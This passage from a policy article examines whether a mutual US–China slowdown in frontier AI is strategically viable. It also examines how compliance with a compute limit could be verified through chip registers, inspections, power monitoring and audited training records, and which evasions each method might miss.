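But a short American lead is also a reason for the two countries to slow down together. IFP expects Chinese organisations to have wide access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026. If so, restricting such a model in America would gain only a few months. Two nearly equal countries could also accept the same ceiling more easily, since neither would be freezing itself far behind the other. A large lead would give the United States room to pause alone, but it would also give China more reason to suspect that a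 freeze was meant to keep it behind.

A simple example shows how long a one-sided pause would take to erase a lead. Measure each country's speed in months of progress per calendar month, with 1 as the normal American pace. Then:

time until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (Chinese speed − American speed)

If the United States has a seven-month lead and stops completely while China continues at speed 1, the lead lasts 7 ÷ (1 − 0) = 7 months. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would reduce the lead to one month, and a one-year pause would put China five months ahead. The table shows how much these results depend on the assumptions.

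| Lead today | US stops, China keeps its pace | US stops, China's pace halves | US slows to half pace, China to three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

Amodei's proposed waiting period of up to 90 days is a milder case. If each wait delayed American companies by a full three months and China didn't slow at all, a seven-month lead would last through two waits but not a third. Amodei accepts this limit. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow only by as much as their companies' lead, and he wants chip controls to increase that lead.

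Most people who oppose a one-sided pause assume that China would continue at the same speed. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, disputes this. It argues that Chinese developers follow American ones closely by training on the output of American models, copying methods that American laboratories have already shown to work and renting American chips. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would soon run out of things to copy. The analysis estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely.

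ChinaTalk makes two further points:

- If American companies held finished models back for six more months, Chinese developers would get them six months later too, so the gap might not change much.
- Each step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its chips loses only about a third of a step.

The analysis weakens the case against a short pause more than the case against a long one, because Chinese developers could continue on their own, if more slowly, and would no longer need to copy American models once they had caught up. The table also assumes steady progress. Epoch AI's index supports this so far, with the frontier rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a seven-month lead at that point could become much bigger. Opponents of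 a pause fear losing the lead then, while supporters fear that both countries will reach that point with no way of stopping.

Washington tightened its rules on chip rental in November, and American developers have made their models harder to copy. Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, has delayed releases for lack of chips. If the Chinese lag grows well beyond nine months in 2027, that will support ChinaTalk's view that Chinese progress depends on American models and chips. If it stays at six or seven months, Trump's assumption will look better. This is only a partial test, because cutting off a follower differs from slowing the leader.

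Even a clear answer might not change American policy. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Her paper *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes the implicit answer as "the larger, the better". IFP thinks tighter controls could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. But unless officials name a sufficient lead before they reach it, any lead can seem too small. Trump hasn't named one in his reported remarks, and the Chinese government has published no estimate of the gap in the texts described here.

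### Could anyone check compliance?

Neither the United States nor China has said whether it would admit the other's inspectors, and the Trump administration rejects central control by an international body. The signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian call want verification but haven't said how it would work.

If two countries agreed on a shared limit, inspectors could use four main methods to check that a company's data centre of 100,000 chips was serving customers and not training a forbidden model.

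**Chip registration** would show how many chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so a register could start with their sales. Inspectors could then compare the register with the chips they found. IFP wants the Commerce Department to keep such a register and supports a bill that would require a way to verify chips' locations.

Data-centre inspections confirm the number and type of chips on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 technical paper, suggests that inspectors could then exclude sites too small to matter and concentrate on the rest. A draft treaty published the same year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, goes further by requiring members to accept continuous on-site checks of how declared clusters use their chips. Its notes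 point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance.

**Monitoring power use** with a meter on the power supply could help to show whether chips are training a large model or answering customers' questions, without anyone seeing the company's data. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. When chips are answering questions, demand varies with the time of day. Heat and network traffic give similar clues. The draft treaty also discusses letting inspectors limit the speed of the connections between chips, so that the chips could still answer questions but could not train a large model together.

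**Records of training runs** let inspectors check what a company says it has done. The company would log each piece of work, and inspectors would pick some pieces at random and run them again. If the result didn't match the log, the log would be false. They wouldn't need to repeat much. If a company had falsified 5% of its pieces of work and inspectors re-ran 100 at random, the chance of missing every false one would be:

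0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

This calculation assumes that the company can't predict which pieces the inspectors will choose, that a false entry never reproduces correctly, and that the log covers every chip. IFP also mentions other possible methods, such as secure parts inside chips that confirm how the owner uses the chips, or a trusted AI system that inspects secret files, reports only whether the company has kept the agreement, and then wipes its memory.

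| Method | How ready it is | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Possible now, though no shared register exists | Smuggled chips, or chips whose makers stay outside the scheme |
| Data-centre inspection | Possible now, but intrusive | Sites that nobody has declared |
| Power monitoring | Research stage | Training that resembles ordinary use, or is spread over small sites |
| Re-running training records | Research stage | Work on chips left out of the records |

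All four are vulnerable to undeclared data centres, though this is a less serious problem for large sites. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts. That takes a large grid connection or a power station, and satellites can detect the heat the site gives off. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites with satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales, much as they track nuclear material.

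Small sites are a harder problem. The main risk the technical paper identifies in excluding them is distributed training, in which several small clusters train one model over the internet. If the 100,000 chips were divided among ten sites, each would need only 14 megawatts. The run would probably take longer because the sites would exchange data over slower connections, but researchers are reducing that slowdown.

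Better algorithms have a similar effect. IFP thinks training may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year. If so, a model that takes 33 days to train on the 100,000 chips in the first year could be trained in the same time on 10,000 chips a year later, and on 1,000 chips, using 1.4 megawatts, the year after that. Inspectors could find the first cluster by satellite but might never notice the last. They could therefore reliably check a shared limit for only a few years unless their methods improved as fast as the algorithms. However, only a developer with the newest algorithms could use so few chips, and a company that had stopped doing frontier research might not discover those algorithms.

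A limit on AI that improves itself would be harder to verify than a compute cap. A single run of 10²⁶ operations leaves a visible pattern, but thousands of copies of a model writing code for the next one may resemble ordinary customer use. Many advocates of pacing care most about this limit, yet its violations are the ones power meters are least likely to detect. Inspectors would need to see what the models were working on, and companies and governments guard that information closely.

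A total halt is easier to verify than a limit on training alone, because inspectors can see whether a data centre is switched off even if they can't tell training from ordinary use. IFP warns that without better technology, "pacing" frontier development could become "a euphemism for pausing it". Governments that want to keep today's AI services while restricting the next generation therefore have the most to gain from verification research.

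IFP says that barely 50 people worldwide do this research, "by some optimistic measures", and that most of the promising methods have no working prototype. One obstacle is the price of hardware. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good test cluster tens of millions. IFP asks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation to set up programmes. Ursula von der Leyen's partnerships with Canada, Britain and others include verification. None of the official statements described here gives a budget for it, though governments may be funding some of this work under other headings.

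The United States has funded verification ahead of a treaty before. In 1959, four years before the 1963 test-ban treaty, its defence researchers began Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear explosions. The first Vela satellites went into orbit a week after the treaty took effect.

An equivalent for AI could show whether verification works before any government has to rely on it. IFP suggests a contest in which teams receive small clusters, sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching a cheat. It also wants industry and outside partners to build a data centre designed from the start for verification, and American intelligence agencies to look for ways around its safeguards. If the best cheats kept winning, Washington and Beijing would know not to rely on those methods for a targeted limit. It would be much harder to argue that nobody could check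 compliance if the cheats kept losing. American and Chinese officials could compare methods in their existing dialogue without first agreeing on a limit.
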